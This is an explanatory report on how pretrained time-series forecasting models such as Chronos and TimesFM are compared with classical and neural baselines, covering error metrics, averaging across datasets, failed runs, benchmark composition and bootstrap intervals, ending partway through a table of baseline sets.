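# How pretrained time-series forecasting models are compared with classical and neural baselines

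## Forecasting methods and what a baseline is for

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, and forecasting one means estimating its future values from its past ones. Shops use forecasts to order stock, grid operators to schedule power stations, and central banks to set interest rates. For decades, forecasters fitted a small statistical model to each series separately. In the 2010s, neural networks that learn from thousands of related series at once began to compete with those models. Since 2023, companies and universities have released large networks that can forecast series that were not in their training data. These are called pretrained forecasting models or, in many papers, "time-series foundation models". Each release includes a table comparing the new model's errors with those of older methods, which are called baselines.

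A model's forecast error means little until it is compared with the error of another method, called a baseline. Suppose a chain of shops has monthly sales of one type of umbrella from 2016 to 2025 and wants a forecast for each month of 2026. A model whose forecasts are off by an average of 30 umbrellas a month is useful if repeating the 2025 sales would be off by 50, but not if it would be off by 25.

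The series is the 120 recorded months of sales. The context is the part of the series that a method receives when it forecasts, which can be up to 120 values here, though many networks take a shorter window. The horizon is the twelve months to be forecast. Umbrella sales repeat a yearly pattern, so the season is twelve steps long. A covariate is an additional input series. *$t_0$* (2026), the report on a pretrained model of that name, notes that demand responds to promotions, holidays, weather and local events. Chen and Wang's review, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), admits future covariates only if the forecaster knows them when making the forecast. The chain could therefore use its promotion calendar for next October, but not next October's rainfall, which it doesn't yet know.

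A point forecast gives one number per month. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, often as quantiles. Sales should stay below the 95% quantile nineteen times in twenty, so a shop that wants to avoid running out would order up to that level. Even crude methods can produce quantiles. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, suggests using the fifth-largest of 100 past observations as the 95% quantile, which for the umbrella's 120 months means the sixth-largest. If the chain places one order for the whole year, it needs the distribution of the annual total. Twelve separate monthly quantiles don't provide this, because it also depends on whether a bad spring tends to precede a bad summer. Methods that simulate whole future paths do, since one can add up the sales in each path and look at the spread of the totals.

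### Local methods, task-specific models, pretrained models

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used pretrained model from Amazon, sorts forecasting methods into three groups by where their parameters come from. Much of the literature uses the same groups.

Local methods estimate their parameters from one series at a time, so the umbrella's model learns from the umbrella's 120 months and nothing else. The simplest has no parameters to estimate:

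- **Seasonal naive** repeats the value from one season earlier. The forecast for March 2026 is the figure for March 2025.
- **Exponential smoothing** forecasts with a weighted average of the past in which the weights shrink geometrically. In its plainest form $\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat y_t$, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the latest month has weight 0.3, the month before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147; fuller versions smooth a trend and a set of seasonal effects in the same way.
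- **ARIMA** (autoregressive integrated moving average) first takes differences between successive values, or between the same month in successive years, until the series has no drift. It then predicts the next difference from recent differences and recent forecast errors.
- **Theta** removes the seasonal pattern and splits what remains into a straight trend line and a line with exaggerated short-term movement. It extrapolates both, averages them and puts the season back.

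Software now chooses the exact form of these models automatically, but a person still has to supply the season length. A statistical ensemble averages the forecasts of several of these models.

Task-specific models are trained on all the series of one dataset for one forecasting task. For the chain, a single set of parameters is fitted to the sales histories of every product it stocks, so the model learns what umbrellas, raincoats and sun hats have in common.

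- **DeepAR**, which Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, developed at Amazon, is a recurrent network. At each step it takes in the previous value and the covariates and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution; it draws a value from that distribution, feeds it back in as if it had happened, and continues to the end of the horizon. Many such runs make up the probabilistic forecast.
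- **N-BEATS**, from Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, is a long chain of small fully connected networks. Each block produces a partial forecast together with a reconstruction of its own input, and subtracts the reconstruction before passing the remainder on. The final forecast is the sum of the partial ones.
- **PatchTST**, from Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, cuts the context into overlapping pieces of 16 steps called patches and feeds them to a Transformer, the architecture behind language models. All series share its weights, but each forecast uses only its own series' past.
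- **DLinear** separates the context into a moving-average trend and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results. With a three-year window and a twelve-month horizon each layer has 12 × 36 = 432 weights, apart from any constant terms. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, built it to find out whether the Transformer forecasters of the time needed their complexity.
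- **Boosted trees**, of which XGBoost is the best-known implementation, turn forecasting into a table. Each row holds recent sales, the calendar month and the price, and a sequence of small decision trees predicts the outcome, each tree correcting the errors left by the trees before it.

DeepAR can also forecast a product with hardly any history, because it has learned how similar products behave. A local method cannot estimate a seasonal pattern for a raincoat that has just gone on sale. But a chain with only three products has little data to train a network on. The reference work *Forecasting* (2020) describes such small collections as a large part of practical forecasting, and scaling neural networks down to them as an open difficulty.

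Pretrained models use the same parameters for every task, so the umbrella's 120 months of data serve only as context and don't change the parameters.

- **Chronos** divides each value by the average absolute size of the context and sorts the result into one of about 4,000 bins. It then predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. If average sales are 200 a month, a bin is about one and a half umbrellas wide. Sampling bin after bin yields many possible futures.
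- **TimesFM**, from Google, is also a Transformer but reads patches of raw numbers. The first version, which *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023) describes, could already predict a patch longer than the ones it read. The third takes patches of 32 steps and returns nine quantiles for every month, with the median as its point forecast, according to Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, a comparison of that version with classical methods. The umbrella's history fills three of its patches and most of a fourth.
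- **Prompted language models** are general chatbots' underlying models put to a use their makers did not intend. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) presents the method known as LLMTime: write the past values out as digits, ask for a continuation, and read the continuation as a forecast.

A forecaster's category depends more on how it is used than on its architecture. GPT4TS, a forecaster built on the language model GPT-2, counts as task-specific in the Chronos paper because its developers retrain parts of it for each dataset.

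Methods across the three groups also differ in how they forecast several steps ahead. ARIMA, DeepAR and the original Chronos predict one step, treat the prediction as data, and predict the next, which Zeng and colleagues call iterated forecasting. N-BEATS, PatchTST and DLinear use direct forecasting, which outputs the whole horizon at once. Errors accumulate in iterated forecasting, so it suits short horizons and accurate one-step models. Direct forecasting does better when the horizon is long or a good one-step model is hard to find. If every baseline iterates and the new model does not, the comparison may therefore mostly measure the effect of this choice. Zeng and colleagues suspected this of the early Transformer papers.

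### Zero-shot, in-domain and fine-tuned use

A pretrained model can forecast umbrella sales in three ways. In zero-shot use, it forecasts a dataset without any training on it. In-domain use means the dataset was part of the pretraining collection, except for the test months. Fine-tuning continues the training on the dataset, here the chain's own sales records, before any forecast.

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on 28 datasets holding about 890,000 series, then tested it in-domain on 15 of those and zero-shot on 27 others. Without fine-tuning, the Chronos models were about level with the best task-specific networks on the zero-shot datasets. A small version fine-tuned on those datasets had the lowest error of all the methods tested there.

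The term "zero-shot" has more than one meaning. Ansari and colleagues use it to imply that the dataset is new to the model. Chen and Wang mean only that no parameters change at forecast time, and treat whether the pretraining data contained the series as a separate question. Under their definition, a model could forecast "zero-shot" a series it had been trained on. This report uses the stricter sense, in which the dataset is new to the model.

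Fine-tuning a pretrained model does not always reduce its forecasting error. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested pretrained models on series drawn from the logs of business processes such as hospital billing. It ran each model zero-shot, with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA, which needs less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Both kinds of fine-tuning tended to reduce the error, by amounts that varied across datasets, but occasionally increased it. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) describes a similar choice for language models between prompting, which is flexible and needs no training data, and fine-tuning, which needs plenty of data and computation but may be more accurate on specialised series.

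### Forecasting from several cut-off dates

To test any of these methods on the umbrella, the chain must hold back some of the monthly sales data it already has. It could forecast 2025 using only data up to December 2024, then compare the forecasts with actual sales. Svetunkov (2025) calls this fixed-origin evaluation in *Rolling Origin* and warns that an outlier or a sudden change of level in the held-back year can make a poor model look better than a good one. For example, if a competitor's shop closed in February 2025 and the chain's umbrella sales jumped, whichever method happened to forecast high would look best.

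Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from successive cut-off dates. With a cut-off at the end of every month from December 2022 to December 2024, the chain gets 25 twelve-month forecasts per method. Because the forecasts overlap, they provide less evidence than 25 independent tests, but no single unusual month determines the result. At each cut-off, a method's inputs, parameter estimates and settings may be based only on what was known by then.

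Chen and Wang use such a design on monthly American data on prices, industrial production and interest rates. They choose each model's settings using forecasts whose outcomes fall before 2020, then keep those settings fixed. From December 2019 they forecast every month, re-estimating the models each December and giving them the newest observations in the other months. The data end in December 2024, which leaves 60 cut-offs for forecasts one month ahead but only 49 for forecasts twelve months ahead, because the twelve-month outcomes for the last eleven cut-offs fall after the data end.

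Published comparisons differ in how many cut-offs they use per series. Ansari and colleagues scored every method once per series, on the last part of the series, and relied on having 42 datasets to average out chance results. Ebrahim and colleagues used three cut-offs per series for part of their test on real data. Pretrained models add a complication, because their training data may extend past the cut-off date even when their context does not.

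### Four claims and the opponent each one needs

"Outperforms existing methods" can mean at least four things, and a table that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

The weakest claim a baseline comparison can support is that the model beats a trivial rule. The usual rule is the seasonal naive forecast, or the last observed value if the series has no season. Beating it shows that the model uses the history for more than copying past values. Some elaborate models have failed even this test. On a dataset of exchange rates, Zeng and colleagues found that repeating the last value beat five Transformer forecasters by around 45%.

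A release may also claim to beat the best classical method that needs little computation. This claim requires a comparison with well-implemented exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, and combinations of them. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) asks how the classical methods in any such comparison were tuned and whether they had the advantages, including averaging, that made them strong in the first place. The best classical method also varies with the data. In the simulations of Ebrahim and colleagues, which covered nine artificial processes at four series lengths, classical methods came first in 20 of the 36 cases, but five different methods shared those wins. A forecaster would not know beforehand which of the five to pick, so a fair baseline is either a combination fixed in advance or a method chosen on earlier cut-offs, rather than the winner picked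 after seeing the test results.

A release that claims an advantage over models trained for the task needs to compare against DeepAR, PatchTST, boosted trees or similar models, trained on the chain's whole catalogue with the promotion calendar and tuned with reasonable effort. Seasonal naive and ARIMA are not substitutes, since neither learns from other products when forecasting one. To isolate what pretraining contributes, Chen and Wang recommend training the same architecture with and without the outside data.

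The last claim is that the model's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the natural baseline is whatever the chain would otherwise run. Accuracy is only one factor. Hyndman lists computing cost, delay, dependence on a vendor and the difficulty of explaining a forecast as drawbacks, but a pretrained model may save labour. In *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) expect many workloads to move from training pipelines built for each task to supplying a pretrained model with the right context.

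A pretrained model can be faster or slower than a classical method. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 steps each. Per series, Theta took 9 milliseconds, automatic exponential smoothing 107 and automatic ARIMA 2,370, each on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 25 on a consumer graphics card. At those speeds, a catalogue of 10,000 products would take Theta a minute and a half, TimesFM-3 about four minutes and ARIMA more than six and a half hours, though ARIMA's work is easy to divide among cores. Google released the weights of TimesFM-3 for non-commercial use only, so the chain would need a separate licence to forecast with them.

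## How errors are scored and averaged across datasets

The single figure that a release reports for each method comes from averaging over the steps of the horizon, then the series of a dataset, the cut-off dates and finally the datasets. Any of these averages can change which method ranks first. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such averaging procedure in full. The benchmark consists of 100 tasks, each combining a dataset with a horizon, a set of cut-off dates and an error measure.

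### Errors of point forecasts

An error of 30 umbrellas and an error of two degrees Celsius have no meaningful average. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units by dividing the forecast's average error by the typical change in the series from one season to the next. For a series with $T$ past values, season length $m$ and horizon $H$,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|, \qquad a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|,$$

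where $y_t$ is the actual value and $\hat y_t$ the forecast. The scale $a$ is the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made over the history. The MASE of a dataset is the average over its series.

For example, a raincoat has quarterly sales of 10, 20, 30 and 20 in 2024 and 14, 22, 36 and 24 in 2025. The year-over-year changes are 4, 2, 6 and 4, so their average, $a$, is 4. A model forecasts 18 and 26 for the first two quarters of 2026, and actual sales are 15 and 27. The errors are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the MASE is 2/4 = 0.5. Seasonal naive forecasts 14 and 22, so its errors are 1 and 5 and its MASE is 0.75. That isn't exactly 1 because the scale comes from the history and the errors come from the test period.

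MASE is lowest, on average, for a forecast of the median outcome. Suppose a spare part sells nothing on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four. Forecasting zero, the median, gives an average absolute error of 2.0, while forecasting two, the mean, gives 2.4, so a shop that followed the better-scoring forecast would stock none of the part. Squared error, which many papers on neural forecasters use, is lowest for the mean instead and can rank the same methods differently. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on application traffic from the payment platform Alipay. The methods' rankings by absolute and by squared error had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

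If a product hardly ever sells, the scale $a$ is close to zero and the MASE becomes very large. Shchur and colleagues checked their 100 tasks for this problem and found no case. The scale also depends on the season length $m$, which Ansari and colleagues derived from the sampling frequency (24 for hourly data, 7 for daily data). With $m = 24$, the seasonal naive forecast of an office building's electricity use on Monday is a copy of Sunday's, which makes it a weak baseline. Shchur and colleagues add that an update to pandas, a common data-handling library, can change the inferred frequency, and with it $m$ and every MASE.

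A low MASE does not guarantee a useful forecast. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark, show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.66 but misses all the spikes in the series.

### Errors of probabilistic forecasts

For probabilistic forecasts Shchur and colleagues use the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which scores a forecast at nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. If $\hat y^{(q)}$ is the forecast for level $q$, the loss at that level is

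$$\rho_q = 2\max\{\,q\,(y-\hat y^{(q)}),\;(1-q)\,(\hat y^{(q)}-y)\,\}.$$

At the 90% level, an outcome one unit above the forecast costs 1.8 and an outcome one unit below it costs 0.2. The expected cost is therefore lowest at the value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten, which is the true 90% quantile. SQL divides these losses by the same $a$ as MASE and averages them over levels, steps and series:

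$$\text{SQL} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{9H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\;\sum_{q}\rho_q(y_t,\hat y_t^{(q)}).$$

The published formula sums over the nine levels, while this one averages over them. Summing makes every method's score nine times larger, which doesn't affect comparisons between methods.

For the raincoat's first quarter, suppose a model predicts 12, 18 and 26 for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and sales turn out to be 15. The losses are 0.6, 3 and 2.2, which average 1.93, or 0.48 after dividing by 4. A second model predicts 18 for all three quantiles. Its losses are 5.4, 3 and 0.6, which average 3, or 0.75 after scaling. That equals its MASE for the quarter, and the two scores match for any forecast that gives the same number for every quantile. A method scores better on SQL than on MASE only if the spread of its forecast reflects some of the real uncertainty.

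Ansari and colleagues evaluated Chronos with the weighted quantile loss (WQL), which adds up the losses of all series in a dataset and divides by the sum of all actual values. If one product sells 10,000 units a month and 99 others sell 10 each, the first accounts for 91% of the sales and probably for most of the loss. A chain that cares about total units may want that weighting, but in a comparison of forecasting methods, it can let a handful of large series decide the result.

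### Relative scores and the geometric mean

Scaling by $a$ makes series comparable, but datasets still differ in difficulty. The largest Chronos model has a MASE of 42.6 on the Chronos paper's dataset of daily COVID-19 deaths and 0.50 on the paper's dataset of American economic indicators. In a simple average of MASE over the 27 zero-shot datasets, the COVID-19 dataset alone would contribute more than half of the total.

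Both papers therefore divide a method's error on each task by the error of seasonal naive on the same task. The raincoat model's relative score is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. They combine relative scores across tasks with the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ numbers.

The arithmetic mean of relative errors can lead to contradictory conclusions, depending on which method is the reference. Suppose method X has half the error of method Y on one task and twice the error on another. With Y as the reference, X scores 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so X looks 25% worse. With X as the reference, Y scores 2 and 0.5, so Y looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Ansari and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by Fleming and Wallace that no other average handles such ratios meaningfully. With the geometric mean, changing the reference doesn't change the ranking of the methods, because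 it divides every method's score by the same constant.

A relative score depends on the reference method, and seasonal naive is easy to beat. If a series is pure random noise, normally distributed around a fixed level, the best possible forecast is that level. Seasonal naive instead repeats one noisy past value, so its error combines two independent pieces of noise and is $\sqrt 2$ times as large on average. A method that forecasts the long-run average therefore has a relative score of about 0.71, even though the series has no pattern to find. A relative score of 0.7 can mean that a model has found a pattern, or only that it averages over past values.

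### Skill score and win rate

The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the relative scores. With $E_{rj}$ for the error of method $j$ on task $r$, $E_{r\beta}$ for that of seasonal naive, and $R$ tasks,

$$S_j = 1-\exp\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R \log \frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\Big).$$

A skill score of 0 means a model is no better than seasonal naive, and 1 means its forecasts are perfect. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result cannot dominate the average. This limit is loose, since a single task with a ratio of 0.01 among 100 tasks at 1 still produces a skill score of 4.5%.

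Subtracting skill scores understates the relative difference in error between two good methods. In fev-bench, under SQL, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% and TiRex, another pretrained model, has 42.6%, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. Their geometric mean errors are 0.527 and 0.574 times that of seasonal naive, so Chronos-2's error is about 8% lower. Under MASE, Chronos-2 has 35.5% and the statistical ensemble has 16.4%, a gap of 19.1 points, but Chronos-2's error is about 23% lower.

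The win rate ignores the size of errors and counts how often a method has the lower one. Among $M$ methods,

$$W_j = \frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^R\sum_{k\ne j}\Big(\mathbb 1(E_{rj}<E_{rk})+\tfrac12\mathbb 1(E_{rj}=E_{rk})\Big),$$

where $\mathbb 1$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise, so a tie counts as half a win. Shchur and colleagues prove that this puts methods in the same order as two other common summaries, the average rank and the Elo rating familiar from chess.

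A method's win rate depends on which other methods are compared. An earlier version of the fev-bench paper compared 14 methods, and TiRex had a win rate of 86.7% under SQL. The current version compares 21, including Chronos-2, and TiRex's win rate has fallen to 83.3%, although its skill score is 42.6% in both versions. Adding weak methods instead would have raised its win rate.

The two summaries can also rank methods differently. On fev-bench's 20-task subset, under SQL, automatic exponential smoothing (AutoETS) wins more often than automatic Theta (AutoTheta), 32.2% against 25.0%. But its skill score is lower, at −9.4% against 8.5%, because its forecast distributions are very bad on some tasks. In the zero-shot results for Chronos, the choice of summary changes which method comes first. SCUM, a statistical ensemble, had the best average rank for MASE of all 24 methods, at 8.20, followed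 by the task-specific PatchTST at 8.22 and the largest Chronos model at 8.48. By the geometric mean of the relative scores, PatchTST was first with 0.810, the largest Chronos model was second with 0.823, and SCUM was sixth with 0.838.

The choice between MASE and SQL also changes how the baselines rank. Fev-bench reports the figures below for its strongest baseline from each family and for Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. CatBoost is a boosted-tree method, and TFT, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, is a task-specific network.

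| Method | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE | Win rate, SQL | Skill, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.3% | 26.5% | 67.0% | 38.9% |
| CatBoost | 52.4% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| Statistical ensemble | 47.7% | 16.4% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| TFT | 45.7% | 20.5% | 51.4% | 32.2% |

CatBoost is the strongest baseline for point forecasts, with a skill score within three points of Chronos-Bolt's. TFT is the strongest for probabilistic forecasts, where the gap to Chronos-Bolt is nearly seven points. A paper that reports only probabilistic scores, and whose only trained baselines are boosted trees, would make its model look much further ahead than it is.

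### Runs that crash or time out

Some methods produce no forecast for some tasks, because they crash, run out of memory or exceed a time limit. Leaving out those tasks only for the method that failed would mean scoring the methods on different tasks. Ansari and colleagues therefore gave a failed run a relative score of 1, as if the method had produced the seasonal naive forecast, and Shchur and colleagues did the same.

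Suppose automatic ARIMA (AutoARIMA) has a relative score of 0.70 on three tasks and times out on a fourth, which is then scored as 1. Its geometric mean is $(0.70^3 \times 1)^{1/4} = 0.765$, a skill score of 23.5%. A pretrained model that scores 0.75 on all four tasks has a skill score of 25% and ranks ahead. AutoARIMA would have ranked ahead with any score below 0.92 on the fourth task. It also ranks ahead if the models are compared by number of wins, because it has the better score on three of the four tasks.

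The rule has a practical justification, because a shop that doesn't have a forecast when it needs one will use something simple instead. But it would more likely use a faster classical method than last year's figures. The benchmark designer also chooses the time limit, which in fev-bench is six hours per task on a machine with 16 virtual processor cores.

Failures are common enough to matter in the Chronos results, and less so in fev-bench:

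| Method | No result, Chronos paper (42 datasets) | Failed, fev-bench (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 8 | 4 |
| SCUM (statistical ensemble) | 5 | 4 |
| AutoETS | 3 | 3 |
| AutoTheta | 0 | 0 |

The Chronos paper has no AutoARIMA results for eight datasets. Five of them hold hourly or faster data, and two others hold about 48,000 and 100,000 series. Ansari and colleagues also left the prompted language model LLMTime out of six large datasets because it required too much computation. As with AutoARIMA, they gave it a score of 1 on the missing datasets.

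Whether a score of 1 is too harsh depends on the dataset. AutoARIMA has no result on the monthly series of the M4 forecasting competition, but AutoETS and AutoTheta both had a relative MASE of 0.77 there, so AutoARIMA would probably have scored well below 1. It also has no result on the hourly M4 series, but a score of 1 may well be too lenient there, because every classical method that finished did worse than seasonal naive, and AutoTheta's error was twice that of seasonal naive.

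Calculations from the published values show that setting failures to 1 explains little of the gap between the statistical methods and the Chronos models. AutoARIMA has a relative MASE of 0.941 on the 15 datasets that were also in Chronos's training collection, with its five failures set to 1, and 0.912 on the ten datasets it finished. The largest Chronos model has 0.68 on those ten. In fev-bench, if the statistical ensemble had scored 0.70 on each of its four failed tasks, its skill score under MASE would rise from 16.4% to 17.6%, still well short of Chronos-Bolt's 26.5%. The ensemble's skill score was 15.7% in the earlier version of the fev-bench paper, which counted 11 failures for it. Setting failures to 1 can change the order of two methods with similar scores, but the effect is too small to explain a ten-point lead over 100 tasks.

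If developers report that they trained a pretrained model on a task's data, fev-bench discards the result and substitutes the score of Chronos-Bolt, a strong forecaster. Moirai-2.0 gets this substitute on 28 tasks. This is gentler than the treatment of a classical method that runs out of time, which gets the score of a very weak forecaster. Shchur and colleagues defend the Chronos-Bolt substitute as a way to avoid penalizing developers too heavily for honest disclosure.

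### Which datasets enter the average

Both papers weight every task equally, whether it contains one series or 30,490, as the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition does. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included, as the Chronos tables show.

Over all 27 zero-shot datasets, the largest Chronos model, which is pretrained, and SCUM, a classical ensemble, have nearly equal geometric mean MASE relative to seasonal naive, at 0.82 and 0.84. SCUM has the lower MASE on all eight datasets from the M1, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, which hold mostly short monthly, quarterly and yearly series. Its mean on these is 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Chronos. On the five datasets of electricity and road traffic recorded hourly or faster, Chronos has a mean of 0.80 and SCUM 1.00, with SCUM's failed run on the traffic data counted as 1. The choice of datasets therefore changes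 which model has the lower average error, since SCUM's is 9% lower than Chronos's on the competition datasets and Chronos's is 21% lower than SCUM's on the electricity and traffic datasets.

Most papers on Transformer forecasters in the early 2020s used the long-horizon set, whose best-known members are ETT, Electricity and Traffic. ETT records the oil temperature of electrical transformers at two stations in China, every 15 minutes and every hour, with 69,680 and 17,420 steps per series. Electricity has 321 hourly series of 26,304 steps, and Traffic has 862 hourly series of 17,544 steps from road sensors around San Francisco. The set has nine datasets, four of them versions of ETT, and each is forecast at four horizons, for a total of 36 tasks. Horizons run up to 720 steps, a month of hourly data, and Qiao and colleagues object that such lengths ignore what anyone needs to forecast. Xue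 and colleagues sorted the series of a closely related collection by strength of trend, strength of seasonality and "forecastability", a measure of how regular the signal is. Most fall into a single class with strong seasonality, though the paper gives the share as 66% in one passage and 76% in another. On such data, a model that tracks daily and weekly cycles over long stretches does well, but exponential smoothing with one seasonal pattern does not.

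The 2021 Monash archive is much more mixed than the long-horizon set. Its 42 datasets include the M1, M3 and M4 competition series, hospital product counts, tourism, cash withdrawals and car parts, alongside electricity and traffic data. Yearly tourism series average 24 values, while half-hourly Australian electricity series have about 231,000. A neural network can learn little from 24 values, which is nearly enough data for a simple local method. Classical baselines have therefore done better on Monash than on the long-horizon set.

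Three newer benchmarks target pretrained models. Shchur and colleagues counted their datasets by domain and sampling frequency; the frequencies here are in broader groups.

| Datasets | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 | 4 | 26 |
| Nature | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Cloud computing | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Mobility | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Economics | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Health | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Retail | 4 | 6 | 20 |
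| Hourly or faster | 25 | 24 | 46 |
| Daily or weekly | 23 | 13 | 35 |
| Monthly or slower | 7 | 11 | 15 |

The frequency count for TIME covers 48 of its 50 datasets. Of the three benchmarks, only GIFT-Eval and TIME test forecasts of the same data at several horizons, so GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 55 datasets and TIME has 98 tasks from 50. Shchur and colleagues avoid this repetition because it produces correlated tasks, and their benchmark has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. It is also the only one where methods can benefit from covariates, such as a shop's promotion calendar, which are available in 46 tasks.

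Series length varies just as much. Half of the series in GIFT-Eval have fewer than 200 time points, according to Xue and colleagues. In fev-bench, typical lengths range from 21 yearly values for world tourism to almost 200,000 quarter-hourly values for solar power. This matters because pretrained models gain more from a long context than task-specific networks do. On the Alipay data, the task-specific networks had a lower average error than the pretrained models with a context of 96 steps (0.343 against 0.455), but a higher one with 1,024 steps (0.299 against 0.245). A series of 200 points is too short to provide 1,024 steps of context.

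Xue and colleagues also report that 50.7% of GIFT-Eval's series have little trend, little seasonality and low forecastability, and conclude that such series dominate the benchmark's results. That would be true if the rankings averaged over series, but they average over tasks, so a few datasets with very many short, noisy series could make up half of the series and still have little weight. Within each task, though, noisy data makes competent methods score similarly, and much of their lead over seasonal naive comes from averaging out noise, which a constant forecast would also do.

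Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data for TIME. They took it from governments, industrial partners, open repositories and competitions, preferring sources that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Software flagged series that were nearly constant or that a statistical test could not tell from random noise, and people decided which to keep. The team also replaced extreme outliers with the previous valid value. These steps make the test data cleaner than unfiltered data such as a shop's catalogue, but they probably also widen the gaps between methods, because they remove series on which a sophisticated model has nothing to gain.

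The type of series also affects comparisons between pretrained and task-specific networks. Xue and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of series from eight classes and compared Chronos-2 with CrossFormer, a small task-specific Transformer. Chronos-2 had a 1 to 2% lower average error in all four classes with strong seasonality, while CrossFormer was ahead by 4 to 48% in all four with weak seasonality.

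Shchur and colleagues tested their own mix of tasks by giving equal total weight to each of seven domains, then to each of six frequency groups, and found that the ranking stayed nearly identical. That is true of the pretrained models, which stay ahead of every baseline, but the baselines change order when each frequency group has equal weight. The few quarterly and yearly tasks then count for much more. The statistical ensemble's win rate under SQL rises from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT's falls from 51.4% to 45.5%, so the ensemble overtakes TFT. By skill score, the ensemble also overtakes CatBoost.

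Deliberately choosing which datasets to report can change the ranking of forecasting methods even more than honest differences in benchmark composition. *Cherry-picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) reportedly found that 46% of the methods could be made to look best with four chosen datasets. Qiao and colleagues note that early studies of neural forecasters typically used four to six datasets, and that these varied from study to study. An author can skew the ranking without intending to deceive, by developing a model on a few familiar datasets and then reporting results on the same ones.

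### Bootstrap intervals over tasks

Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much a result depends on the mix of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement from the original 100, so some repeat and about 37 are left out, and recompute one model's win rate or skill score against another. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Each draw keeps all models' results on a task together, so the two models are always compared on the same tasks. If the whole interval for the win rate lies above 50%, the first model's lead does not depend on a few particular tasks.

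With few tasks, the intervals are very wide. AutoARIMA won three of four tasks against the pretrained model, which gives an interval from 25% to 100%, too wide to tell which model is better. With 100 tasks, a win rate of 55% has an interval of roughly 45% to 65%, and a model needs to win about 60 tasks for the whole interval to be above 50%. In fev-bench, Chronos-2's lead over every other model is larger than this uncertainty. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 have skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2%, which are too close to distinguish, and either could rank second with a slightly different choice of tasks.

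The bootstrap only resamples the tasks in the pool, so it can't show how the models do on yearly data if the benchmark has none. If one kind of series is overrepresented in the pool, it is overrepresented in the draws too. The bootstrap also treats each task's score as fixed, so an error in setting up a baseline carries through all 1,000 draws, as does the chance variation from using a single test window. Shchur and colleagues use one window for datasets with more than 2,000 series, though averaging over so many series offsets some of that variation.

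The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the method treats tasks as independent. Fifteen of fev-bench's 100 tasks come from BOOMLET, a collection of monitoring data from cloud software. ETT and a set of Texas electricity data each supply four tasks that use the same measurements at different frequencies. A model that handles one of these tasks well will tend to handle the related ones well, so the benchmark provides fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Resampling whole sources instead of single tasks would account for this. The intervals also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. The 21 methods form 210 pairs, so even if all the methods were equally good, about ten pairs would be expected to show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. A lead over every rival at once, such as Chronos-2's, is much less vulnerable to this objection than an isolated gap between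 two models in the middle of the table.

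## Which baselines model papers and leaderboards include, and why

Chronos-2's lead over the 20 other methods in fev-bench depends on which methods were included. No organization sets a standard list of baselines, so whoever releases a model or runs a leaderboard chooses them. Since 2024, these choices have shifted from methods that someone has to fit or train towards other pretrained models.

The table shows four sets of baselines. Ansari and colleagues chose the first for the release of Chronos. The second comes from *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), developed at Salesforce, the company behind the pretrained model Moirai. The third comes from the 2026 revision of fev-bench by Shchur and colleagues. The fourth comes from TS-Arena, a public leaderboard that collects forecasts before the outcomes occur.

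| Kind of method | Chronos, 2024 | GIFT-Eval, 2024 | fev-bench, 2026 | TS-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rules | Naive, seasonal naive | Naive, seasonal naive | Naive, seasonal naive, drift | Naive, seasonal naive, moving average, seasonal average |
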